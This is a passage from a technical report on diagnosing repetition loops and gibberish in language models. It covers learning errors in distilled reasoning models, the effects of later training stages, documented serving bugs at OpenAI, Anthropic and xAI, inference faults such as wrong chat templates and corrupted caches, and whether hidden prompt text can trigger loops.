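The most informative result is the gap between the student's looping rate of 30% and the teacher's 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as rarely as the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute much of the looping to errors in learning, meaning differences between the probabilities in the training text and those the student learned. The student also looped more than the teacher on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

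Harder problems also led to more loops. The researchers ranked the problems by how often each model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then compared the 20 easiest with the 20 hardest. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% of its answers to the easy ones. Hard problems may also need longer answers, which would give loops more chances to start.

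The two Phi-4 models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found and presented the answer, then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." They reached the answer more often when the problem was easy.

### When the next step is hard to learn

One loop shows what a learning error can look like. On a problem about arranging twelve letters into six two-letter words, OpenThinker3 1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly but then kept restating that the letters in each word were in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the answer off where the final loop began and had both the student and its teacher continue it five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time, while the teacher never did and made substantial progress.

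The researchers call this pattern risk aversion: the model repeats an easy step because it hasn't learned to identify the useful one. Their Proposition 3.1 shows how ordinary training can produce it. Suppose there are n equally common situations, each with its own correct next step. In every situation, the teacher takes the correct step with probability 1 − p and an easy cyclic step, such as restating the problem, with probability p. The student cannot tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them. If q_0 is its probability for the cyclic step and q_i its probability for correct step i, its average loss is

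loss = −p log q_0 − ((1 − p) / n) Σ_i log q_i

The probabilities must add up to one. The loss is then lowest when each probability equals its weight in the formula:

q_0 = p and q_i = (1 − p) / n

With five situations and p at 0.3, the teacher gives the correct step a probability of 0.7 and the cyclic step 0.3. The student spreads the 0.7 evenly over five steps, so each gets 0.14, while the cyclic step keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore picks the cyclic step, even though the teacher gave the correct step a higher probability. The model then returns to a similar situation and picks the cyclic step again. With these teacher probabilities, three indistinguishable steps are enough to cause this, because 0.7 / 3 is less than 0.3.

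This can happen even if no training example contains a loop. The teacher's text only needs to include some backtracking or restatement, which is common in written-out reasoning. Ordinary chat models learn from fewer such examples, and Pipis and colleagues suggest this is why many of them loop less.

### Why a higher temperature only hides the problem

Raising the temperature makes the model choose the cyclic step less often, but it doesn't help the model identify which of the other steps is correct. The table shows the example at different temperatures, treating each step as a single token.

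| Temperature | Teacher takes the correct step | Student takes the correct step | Student takes the cyclic step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 10.4% | 47.9% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 14.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 15.5% | 22.6% |

The student's chance of taking the correct step stays below one in six however high the temperature is, because raising the temperature only makes the six options more equal. If the models could return and try again after every wrong choice, then at a temperature of 1 the student would need about seven attempts on average and the teacher about 1.4.

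Pipis and colleagues tested the idea by training a model with about 85 million weights to find its way through small graphs. Each graph had a start, a junction and five branches, only one of which led to the goal. In the training examples, the path moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. Choosing the right branch was the hard step. With greedy decoding, the model often moved back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal only 5.48% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing a branch at random. When the branches were shorter, the right one was easier to learn and the loops almost disappeared.

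In another version, the training examples sometimes explored wrong branches. At a temperature of 1, the model then reached the goal 72.25% of the time, but its routes averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The researchers retrained their graph models after fixing a mistake in how they handled padding, and their main conclusions stayed the same.)

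Real models show a similar limit. The researchers sampled 50 continuations of the letter problem from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight. At a temperature of 1, the counts were 8 and 32.

Fixing the loops in training can remove the need for a high temperature. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes a method that finds the token where a loop begins and trains the model to prefer other tokens at that position. In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, this reduced the loop rate on hard mathematics and coding prompts from 10.2% to 1.4%. Before the training, the model scored better at higher temperatures, where it looped less. Afterwards, it scored better with nearly greedy decoding than at a temperature of 1, so the higher temperature had apparently helped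 mainly by preventing loops.

### Errors that return at the same decision

A model can also loop when nothing is especially hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues changed the training examples in the graph task to paths that take one of the five branches with equal probability, follow it to the end and start again if it was the wrong one. The model learned probabilities close to the correct 0.2, but the small errors persisted, so the branch with the highest probability on one visit usually had the highest on the next.

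Greedy decoding turned these small preferences into loops. The model returned to the most visited branch in each answer so often that it averaged 11.84 visits, and it reached the goal only 44.43% of the time. Sampling raised the success rate to about 99%. At a temperature of 1, the answers were also about as short as those of a perfect learner. A higher temperature can therefore be a good remedy when the learning errors are small.

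Some of the model's preference for particular branches must come from what it learned in training. The model could see which branch it had already taken, so self-reinforcement could explain why it repeated that choice. But self-reinforcement doesn't explain why the second-ranked branch also stayed the same in 60.29% of consecutive visits, since greedy decoding never chose that branch.

Training on examples that slightly favoured unvisited branches removed these loops. Under greedy decoding, the model never returned to the same branch and always reached the goal.

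The two kinds of error can also combine to make a model prefer a wrong choice it has already tried. In a graph with ten branches, the training examples chose the correct one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. Suppose the model cannot tell the branches apart until it has visited them. After it tries one of those four wrong branches, it can recognise that branch and give it the same probability as in training, 0.125. It has to divide the remaining 0.875 equally among the other nine, about 0.097 each. Greedy decoding then picks the known wrong branch again. Something similar might happen in a self-correction loop that keeps returning to the same rejected answer.

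A few bad training examples can make any of these loops harder to leave. When one in a thousand examples consisted of an endless loop, the model's probability of returning to the start of the loop rose toward 1 as it kept looping. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant or fell.

### Conflicting evidence on size and distillation

*Circular Reasoning* found no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation. The results look less contradictory when numerical loops and statement loops are separate. These are the loop rates on LoopBench for two families of models:

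| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |

In both families, larger models had fewer statement loops, which fits the finding on AIME. Numerical loops did not decline with model size, and in Qwen3 they became more common. The researchers link numerical loops to tasks that require long strings of digits, so a larger model's better reasoning may not help much.

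Distillation doesn't always make looping worse. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which was distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, looped on 15.4% of LoopBench, about half the rate of Qwen3 8B. Model size is also an unreliable guide to looping. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, the two largest Gemma 4 models were the most prone to long self-correction loops.

The strongest closed models in *Circular Reasoning* looped less often than the open ones. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3% of LoopBench and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7%, and neither looped on the AIME or SuperGPQA questions. Both models date from 2025, so these rates are not a reliable guide to the frontier models of late 2026.

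### What later training stages add or remove

After learning to predict text, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then through stages that train it to favour some answers over others. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes six Arabic-centred models with 0.9 to 375 billion weights, attributes their loops to supervised fine-tuning. But Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* model already looped on 15.74% of test prompts before supervised fine-tuning, and on 14.98% afterwards.

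Both developers removed most of the loops in later stages of training. The Jais 3 team used the same method as Liquid AI did for LFM2.5-2.6B and cut the average loop rate from 13.8% to 1.2%. For the 1.2B model, Liquid AI first lowered the rate to 4.32% with preference training that used looping answers as examples of what to avoid. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and added a penalty for repeated sequences. The final rate was 0.36%. If a new version of a model loops more than the old one, its developer may simply have shortened or left out a stage like these.

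Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably prevent loops by itself. It made little difference between the two Phi-4 models, and DeepSeek reported "endless repetition, poor readability, and language mixing" in R1-Zero, which it trained with reinforcement learning but no supervised fine-tuning first. To address these problems in DeepSeek-R1, it added example data before the reinforcement learning. Stray words from another language can therefore come from training as well as from a fault.

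Reinforcement learning can also make a model write nonsense or repeat itself. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine. The standard method compares several answers to the same question, then makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The models eventually wrote mixtures of letters and symbols, and later repeated single words or markers. Qwen2.5 7B collapsed 28% of the way through training, and Llama 3.2 3B collapsed 20% of the way through.

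For almost the whole run, the penalties outweighed the rewards. Wu and colleagues think this kept pushing the model away from well-formed but wrong answers without giving it enough good text to move toward. About 44% of the intermediate steps the method penalised in Qwen2.5 7B were probably correct. The researchers' own method balances rewards and penalties for the final answer, and none of the three models they trained with it collapsed. But it also reduces penalties on steps that seem correct and leaves out a marker that often appeared in the loops, so this comparison alone doesn't show which change prevented the collapse.

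A milder effect may appear only in a model's reasoning. In a LessWrong discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, a commenter quotes OpenAI's o3 as having written "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter compares this to language drift, arguing that o3's writing gradually changed because nothing in training encouraged it to keep a humanlike style. This is plausible if the training rewards only the final answer, but one quotation can't establish the cause. Such text may look meaningless and still precede a correct answer. A serving fault could explain why users saw the text, but not why the model wrote it.

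### Signs that point to training

The best test is to run the same prompt on a clean copy of the weights. For an open-weight model, the investigator can download the files from the developer, check them against any published checksums, and use the recommended chat template and original decoding settings. Sampling may change the wording between runs, so the investigator should look for the same kind of loop at a similar rate.

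| Test | Result that points to training | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Run the prompt on a clean copy | The same kind of loop occurs about as often | The developer may have changed the weights before publishing them |
| Compare easy and hard problems | Loops are more common on hard problems | The Phi-4 reasoning models showed the opposite pattern |
| Compare models from the same family | Smaller models have more statement loops | The larger Gemma 4 models were more prone to self-correction loops |
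| Let a larger model continue from just before the loop | The larger model moves on | A long, confused context can trap the larger model too |

Pipis and colleagues saw the last problem in another AIME answer. The student model had repeated a mistaken argument several times and then begun a second loop when QwQ-32B took over. Using greedy decoding, QwQ-32B fell into the same loop in all five attempts.

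Only testing the clean copy can show whether loops come from ordinary training or from a later change to the model. Secretly substituting a smaller or compressed model might also cause more loops on hard problems. Users of a closed model have no clean copy to test, so for them a link between loops and difficulty is consistent with ordinary training but doesn't rule out a hidden change. If an open model loops on a provider's service but the clean copy doesn't with the same visible prompt and settings, the cause is probably the provider's software, text the provider added, or a change to the model.

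## Checking for faults in the system that runs the model

A sound model can still produce nonsense if the software or hardware running it malfunctions. Many such faults make the answer worse but leave it readable. Errors in calculating the model's scores or sampling from them can also produce word salad or stray characters, because they insert unlikely tokens rather than repeating likely ones.

### Why wrong scores produce word salad

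At each step, the serving system calculates the model's scores, chooses a token and turns the token's number into text. An error in any of these tasks can produce a token that would almost never appear otherwise. Neighbouring numbers in a vocabulary usually belong to unrelated tokens, so a number that is wrong by one usually gives an unrelated word.

The table shows what happens to a 500-token answer if every token has the same independent chance of being wrong.

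| Chance of error per token | Expected wrong tokens | Answers with at least one | Likely appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 5% | Nearly always normal |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 39% | An occasional stray word or character |
| 1% | 5 | 99% | Readable text with several odd errors |
| 20% | 100 | Nearly all | Word salad |

The wrong tokens also become part of the context. A model can often recover from one, but after many it has to continue text that no longer makes sense.

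Word salad is better evidence of a serving fault than a verbatim loop is, because random errors tend to break loops. If each token has a 10% chance of being wrong, the software will copy a ten-token sentence exactly only 35% of the time. But a loop doesn't rule out a serving fault, because some faults repeat the same mistake. Software that ignores the end-of-text token, for example, can keep a model writing until it starts to loop. Disturbed activations can also start a loop, as Hiraoka and Inui found when they activated random neurons. *Ekka* (2026), which analyses 70 reports of silent errors in the software that runs language models, puts nonsense and repetitive loops in the same category, "bogus output".

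### ChatGPT in February 2024

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began sending users nonsense. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) reported invented words and incomplete sentences, and Gizmodo quoted a user who noticed that replies started normally and then became incoherent.

According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimization introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The inference kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), gave wrong results only in certain GPU configurations, so the same model could have answered one user properly while sending nonsense to another. This explanation also fits replies that start well and then go wrong, because errors have fewer chances to occur in a short opening.

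OpenAI posted its first notice at 11:40 p.m. UTC and reported seven minutes later that it had identified the problem. ChatGPT was working normally by 7:14 the next morning. OpenAI didn't say when the fault began, so it is unclear how long users received nonsense before the company noticed. It also didn't describe the fix or estimate how many people the fault affected.

### Claude in August and September 2025

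Anthropic took weeks to find three bugs that affected its Claude models in 2025, partly because the bugs overlapped and each caused different symptoms. The table is based on Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

| Bug | What went wrong in the answers | Scope | Began | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Lower quality | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% at the peak | August 5 | September 4 |
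| Output corruption | Thai or Chinese characters in English text, syntax errors in code | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 | September 2 |
| Token-selection error | Unlikely tokens in place of the most likely one | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25–26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

The first bug sent requests to servers configured for a future context window of one million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, sent many more requests to those servers. The 16% figure is for the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's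 coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, the peak was only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The second bug came from a misconfiguration on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Anthropic reversed the change after eight days and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

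The third bug was harder to diagnose. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate form of top-k to find the most likely tokens. Any mistakes should have affected only the least likely tokens, but the software sometimes dropped the most likely one. Suppose the right token has a probability of 98% and another has 1%. If the software drops the right token, it rescales the remaining 2% to 100%, and the other token's probability rises from 1% to 50%.

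A workaround for an earlier problem with number formats had hidden this bug. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. In the 16-bit format, 0.4010 and 0.4000 both become about 0.4004, while 32 bits keep them apart. Two steps could therefore give different results for which token was most likely, and that token could be dropped. Anthropic added the workaround in December 2024 and removed it on August 26, 2025, believing that it had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed the error in the approximate top-k.

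The third bug was also inconsistent, so the same prompt might fail once and work the next time. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), and its behavior could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic switched to an exact top-k and did more of the arithmetic in 32 bits, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

The misrouting lasted 30 days before the main fix. Anthropic first described two of the bugs on September 9, five weeks after the misrouting began, in its running incident report *Model output quality* (2025). It published a full account of all three bugs on September 17.

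Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, according to the postmortem (quoted in Willison, 2025). When complaints rose on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. It has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use.

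In a comment that InfoQ quotes, Mike Hearn criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. His criticism seems fair for the token-selection error, because a test could have compared the approximate top-k with an exact one without anyone having to judge the model's answers. But the bug depended on the surrounding operations, so a test of the top-k code alone might have missed it. Unit tests would not have caught the misrouting.

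Some users suspected that Anthropic had lowered quality to save computing power. The company replied that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify this, but saving computing power would be unlikely to put Thai characters in English answers. Misrouting is harder to tell apart from a deliberate reduction, because it lowered the quality of answers but left them readable.

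### Grok in August 2026

On August 19, 2026, Grok Lite, a version of xAI's chatbot, began sending users strings of unrelated words. *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (McKay, 2026) describes a user who asked for a PDF and got text beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets". Another user sent a single word and received "app scale designs with that and to your horse choose batch".

The fault seemed to affect people using Grok.com but not Grok's account on X, according to *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's report. Refreshing the session often helped, but some users still got gibberish after several attempts. TechCrunch could not reproduce the problem, and xAI did not answer its request for comment.

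xAI does not appear to have published a cause, a fix or an end date. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes to the company a statement that the word salad was a "rare temporary generation glitch". McKay traces those words to a reply from the Grok account on X and points out that a chatbot is a poor source on its own malfunctions. The reply is text from the model, which cannot inspect the servers that run it, so it is not a finding. The word "bug", which the OECD attributes to xAI, doesn't identify a cause either.

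The words in the gibberish are a small clue. Five of the eleven words in the second example ("with", "that", "and", "to" and "your") are among the most common in English. Random choices from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would almost never include so many. The scores therefore probably still reflected how common each word is, but hardly depended on the context. An error in the attention calculation, damaged weights or a very high temperature could each have this effect. The sudden start and the difference between Grok.com and X suggest a fault in one part of the service, but they would also fit a faulty new version of the model behind Grok Lite.

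### Faults that people running open models meet

Someone who runs an open model has to set up much of what a provider normally handles, and many mistakes don't stop the program. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined five programs for running models, including llama.cpp and vLLM, and found that over 35% of bugs had symptoms other than a crash. The researchers recommend checking for garbled characters, incoherent text, inconsistent answers, abnormal lengths and repeated strings. These checks can miss the most common symptom of silent errors in *Ekka*, where the answers in 43.8% of issues looked valid but scored worse on standard tests. Faulty kernels, the kind of error behind ChatGPT's nonsense, caused 24.5% of the silent errors.

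#### Wrong chat template

With the wrong chat template, the model receives a conversation in a format it didn't learn. The fault is easy to recognise when the model writes both sides of the conversation, as in Raschka's example. Smaller mistakes, such as adding the start-of-text token twice, may only make the answers worse.

To check the template, the investigator can print the token IDs that the model receives and compare them with those that the developer's own code produces for the same conversation. The two lists should match at every position. Comparing the visible text is less reliable, because many programs hide special tokens.

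#### Missing stop token

A model may correctly end its answer with an end-of-turn token that the software doesn't recognise as a signal to stop. The software then requests another token, and the model adds an invented user message, a second copy of the answer or something unrelated.

If the end-of-turn token appears partway through the raw token IDs, the model ended its turn but the software kept generating. With this fault, almost every request should run to the length limit, even a question like "What is 2 + 2?" A model that loops because of its training should still answer most easy questions normally.

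#### Overflowing context

Every model has a maximum context length. Some programs reject a conversation that exceeds it, while others silently drop the oldest tokens or let the model continue past the positions it was trained on.

Suppose the context limit is 4,096 tokens and the prompt takes up 1,000. After 3,500 tokens of output, the total is 404 over the limit, so a program that drops the oldest text has removed the first 404 tokens of the prompt, which may include the system prompt or the question. As the answer continues, the model's own output fills more of the context, and any repetition in it has more influence. If the program keeps the rest of the key-value cache without recomputing it, the model also loses its attention sink, normally the first token, which seems to help it write fluently.

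Overflow is easy to test for because it depends on the combined length of the prompt and answer, not their subject. If the investigator shortens the prompt by 500 tokens, the failure should begin about 500 tokens later in the answer.

#### Corrupted key-value cache

An error in the key-value cache can affect every later token. A software bug might mix up two requests or read the wrong part of memory. Hardware can also cause a soft error, a temporary fault that changes a stored bit without damaging the chip.

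The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. In the 16-bit format that many models use, changing the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, while changing the highest bit of its exponent gives about 1.7 × 10^38. The first change would probably go unnoticed, but the second could overwhelm every other number in the calculation.

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injected such faults at random points while models were running, with 4,000 runs per model. On average, 21.7% of runs behaved abnormally after one fault and 85.6% after eight. If each fault acted independently, the rate after eight would be 85.9%, so the faults don't seem to make one another much worse. The measured rates include crashes, so they are not rates of gibberish, and they don't show how often soft errors occur in practice.

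The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) separates errors that occur while the model reads the prompt from those that occur as it produces the first token or later ones. An error during reading mainly damages the stored context, while an error at the first token directly changes how the answer begins. The output may still be fluent after an error. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) studies how hardware errors lead to hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, using a tool that flips chosen numbers of bits in a model's weights or activations.

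Many servers keep one copy of the cache for text that several requests share, such as a system prompt. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) studies bit flips in these shared blocks, which affect only the requests that begin with that text. Every user of one application might therefore get bad answers while users of other applications on the same server get good ones, and an investigator could mistake this for a problem with the system prompt. The researchers reported the weakness to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026 and proposed a patch, but the maintainers declined it because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

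The investigator can test for a corrupted cache by turning off cache sharing, restarting the program and running the same prompt again. If the failure disappears and returns only when sharing is turned back on, a software bug is more likely than a random hardware error.

#### Aggressive quantization

Quantization rounds a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. Although this changes the model itself, people often encounter it as a serving problem because the serving program can round the weights while loading the model.

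A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and an 8-bit number can take 256. A simple method spaces these values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in a group. The table shows the largest possible rounding error for two invented groups.

| Weights in the group | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| All between −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 |
| The same, plus one weight of 1.0 | 0.0022 | 0.0367 |

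When weights are stored in 4 bits, a single unusually large weight raises the possible error for all the others to more than a third of their maximum size. Better methods quantize weights in small groups or treat large weights separately, so two 4-bit versions of the same model can differ in quality.

Rounding errors from quantization slightly change the logits at every step. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this may be enough to swap their ranking and lead the answer into a loop. The errors remain after a restart, so the quantized model should fail at a similar rate each time it is restarted.

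The best test is to compare the loop rates of the 16-bit and quantized versions. The investigator needs about 200 outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the true rate from 2% to 8% at the usual 5% significance level. Some programs also quantize the key-value cache, so the investigator should test that setting separately.

### Signs of a serving fault

A sudden start is a useful sign of a hidden change if the user has changed nothing, because a model's tendency to loop stays the same unless someone alters the model or how it runs. But the change may not be in the serving system. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 to changes in the product and reports that the API and inference layer were unaffected. The fault may also be older than the complaints. In 2025, the misrouting had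 been going on for more than three weeks when complaints rose.

Failures on many unrelated prompts are stronger evidence of a system fault than failures on one kind of task. Loops that come from training tend to occur on certain tasks, such as long lists or hard mathematics, while a fault in the scoring or sampling can corrupt even the reply to a greeting. An investigator can keep a set of about 20 short, easy prompts and run it whenever users report problems. If half of them suddenly return nonsense, task difficulty is not the cause. The set should include several system prompts, since a damaged shared cache would affect only one of them.

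It also helps to send the same prompts to another platform that offers the same model. At the peak of Anthropic's misrouting, 30 new conversations with Sonnet 4 would have had a 99.5% chance of including at least one misrouted request, compared with about 5% on Bedrock at that platform's own peak. In early August, when the bug affected only 0.8% of requests, the chance would have been about 21%. A misrouted request could also have produced a normal-looking answer, so a small test that finds nothing is weak evidence that the service is working properly.

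A failure that disappears on retry may come from a fault on one server, but it may also be a chance loop, because a healthy service can answer the same prompt differently each time. The retry should use a new conversation, because sticky routing can send an existing one back to the faulty server, and gibberish already in the context can affect the next answer. If the failure continues in new conversations, at different times and on different machines, a temporary fault is unlikely. A wrong template, an unrecognised stop token or a badly quantized file could still be responsible, because these faults are present on every machine that uses the same files and settings.

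## Checking whether hidden prompt text could be the cause

If a service loops on a prompt that a clean copy of the model handles well, the provider may have added hidden text, which could start a loop in several ways. But in the cases that companies have admitted, hidden instructions mostly changed the subject or quality of the answers and left them readable. Some of the oddest outputs that people blamed on leaked prompts in 2026 came from a few characters that users had typed themselves.

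### How added text could start a loop

A model processes hidden and visible text as one sequence, so anything in a user's message that can start a loop could also start one if it appeared in a hidden instruction.

The simplest possibility is that the added text gives the model repeated text to copy. Suppose a provider's software inserts the same 40-word reminder before every message. After 30 messages, the context holds 30 copies, and induction heads can attend to all of them. Because conversation separates the copies, they probably encourage copying less than the back-to-back sentences that Xu and colleagues tested. A loop that began this way should contain wording from the reminder. If the loop repeats only the model's own answer, the model isn't copying the reminder.

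Added text can also break the chat template, for instance if software inserts an instruction in the wrong place or rewrites a user's message without closing the turn. Such a mistake should affect most requests that receive the added text, whatever their subject.

Text unlike anything in the training data is another risk. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) warn that some ways of splitting text into tokens can leave a model handling certain text poorly. A byte-level tokenizer builds tokens from bytes, and many non-English characters take several bytes, so a token can end partway through a character. Jang and colleagues suspect that models are prone to mishandling these incomplete tokens when they appear next to unfamiliar ones. Some inputs reliably prevent a model from stopping. But a company's instructions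 are usually ordinary prose, so they would rarely cause such problems unless faulty software garbled them.

Finally, the instructions may be impossible to follow together. Suppose a hidden instruction requires exactly ten sources for every answer, and the user asks about a subject on which the model knows only four. The model could stop at four and explain why. It could also invent six, repeat some, or enter a self-correction loop in which it keeps drafting and rejecting the list.

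All four explanations are plausible, but no published study appears to have tested whether hidden prompt edits cause loops. The available evidence comes from incidents, and the best-documented one involved no hidden edit.

### Claude's replies to "see the below"

In late July 2026, users discovered that Claude Opus 5 sometimes answered an almost empty message with a short story, a technical document or what looked like another person's request. One such message was "see the below" followed by a long dash. The forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reported that this seemed to happen with Opus 4.8 too. Its writer at first thought that Claude was showing other users' prompts, but later concluded that the model was continuing a message that looked unfinished.

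*What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) describes some unsettlingly specific replies. One was an accurate short biography of Nicholls's late father, a science fiction critic, though Nicholls recalled telling Claude only his father's name and profession. Other replies included a request to rewrite a story about a duck and a dialogue between a "Human" and an "Assistant" about a paper Nicholls had worked on.

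Nicholls thought these were extremely unlikely to be leaks. The supposed users shared Claude's verbal habits, such as "load-bearing" and "genuinely". The personal details matched his life, so they had not come from a stranger's conversation. Claude's memory feature had added information about him to the context, and the model could have learned the rest of his father's biography from public text. Its training had also included many user messages, so it could invent one without retrieving a real one.

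Finlayson's output from Perplexity contained a conversation between two labelled speakers. Claude produced the same format without leaking anyone's conversation, which makes the Perplexity output look less mysterious.

### Testing the leaked-template explanation

*I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026), a blog post, measures a related version of the effect using messages that contained only punctuation. It reports 649 calls through Amazon's Bedrock platform and 720 through Anthropic's API. Claude Opus 5 ran the tests on itself, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed the findings and rejected two of them.

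These are some of the results from an early comparison of different messages:

| Entire message | Average output tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 | Often a document |
| `---` | 1,326 | Often a document |
| `___` | 666 | Often a document |
| `===` | 464 | Often a document |
| `--` | 96 | Claude pointed out that the message looked empty |
| `hi` | 34 | A normal reply |

The blogger attributes the effect to Markdown, a system for formatting plain text with symbols. In Markdown, `##` starts a heading and `---` draws a line across the page, while `--` has no special meaning. The model may therefore treat either of the first two as the start of a document.

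The rule isn't exact, since `===` means nothing in Markdown without text above it, and a lone `>` starts a quotation but had no effect. The averages are also rough, because the comparison used only 72 calls across about 15 messages, and ten identical calls with `---` produced anywhere from 17 to 4,867 tokens.

Some replies began in the middle of a word, so part of the chat template might have leaked. To test this, the blogger sent a partial document header ending with `layout: post`. Claude's replies began with fragments such as `_id:` and `_title:`, which turned the user's last word into `post_id:` and `post_title:`. A fixed piece of leaked template couldn't have matched the user's last word this way.

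That result doesn't rule out that the software failed to mark the end of the user's message, which would also have made the model continue it. But the blogger then sent an ordinary sentence that broke off mid-word, and in all 12 runs Claude replied that the message seemed to have been cut off. When the same kind of break came inside a document header, the model continued the text. A missing marker should have affected both messages, so the way the model interpreted the visible text is the better explanation.

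### When a system prompt prevents the failure

Most of the blogger's tests used no system prompt. Adding one made a large difference to how often Claude answered `---` with a document:

| System prompt on Anthropic's API | Replies that were documents |
|---|---|
| None | 7–10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant.", reasoning off | 9 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant.", reasoning on | 1 of 12 |
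| One line describing a chat with a user | 0 of 24 |

In this case, text hidden from chat users would have prevented the strange output. An investigator should therefore check whether the software has left out its usual instructions, as well as whether it has added new ones. If a developer sees a failure through the API but not in the company's chat application, the cause may be that the API request lacks the application's system prompt.

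The blogger was too optimistic in concluding that ordinary chatbots were safe from the effect. A result of 0 in 24 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 12%, and the test covered only one message. Nicholls got several hundred anomalous replies from "see the below" and its variants, many of them in Claude's own application. In the discussion of *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, one user reported that a version of the prompt worked about 70% of the time, while another failed to produce the effect in more than 30 attempts. A third compared accounts on the same subscription tier and concluded that some could not produce it, perhaps because Anthropic handled their requests differently.

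After August 2, Nicholls could no longer reliably trigger the effect on Opus 5, although it still worked better on Opus 4.8. He suspected that Anthropic had patched it, which would make the hidden change a fix rather than the cause, but the company had not commented publicly.

### When the replies did loop

Most of the shared replies were fluent, and only a few looped. In one of the blogger's runs with reasoning turned off, Claude wrote out its reasoning anyway. Within about 1,500 characters, it had identified the message as empty and drafted a suitable two-sentence reply. It then kept announcing that it had finished, writing "Done." on 27 lines, "Final." on 23 and "Answer." on 22, along with "End.", "Output.", "Now.", "Ship." and "Emit." Of the output's 262 non-blank lines, 195 had fewer than 12 characters. After more than 5,300 characters, the model wrote that it was stuck in a loop and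 gave the reply it had drafted earlier.

This resembles how the Phi-4 reasoning models found an answer and then announced it endlessly. A detector that checks only for exact copies could also miss the loop because of the mixture of words.

Nicholls saw a simpler case in which one reply began "This is a self-perpetuating loop" and then repeated "Please break the loop" several dozen times until he stopped it. Another reply contained a note in brackets that the text had degraded into repeated tokens for about 2,000 characters. The model had written the note instead of the repetition, so anyone counting loops from descriptions of these outputs would have wrongly included this reply.

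These examples show that a few visible characters can be enough to start a loop. Neither writer reported a loop rate, so we can't tell from these examples how often this happens.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

The most detailed public description of a deliberately hidden change is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic published this one on June 9, 2026, the day Fable 5 became available to the public.

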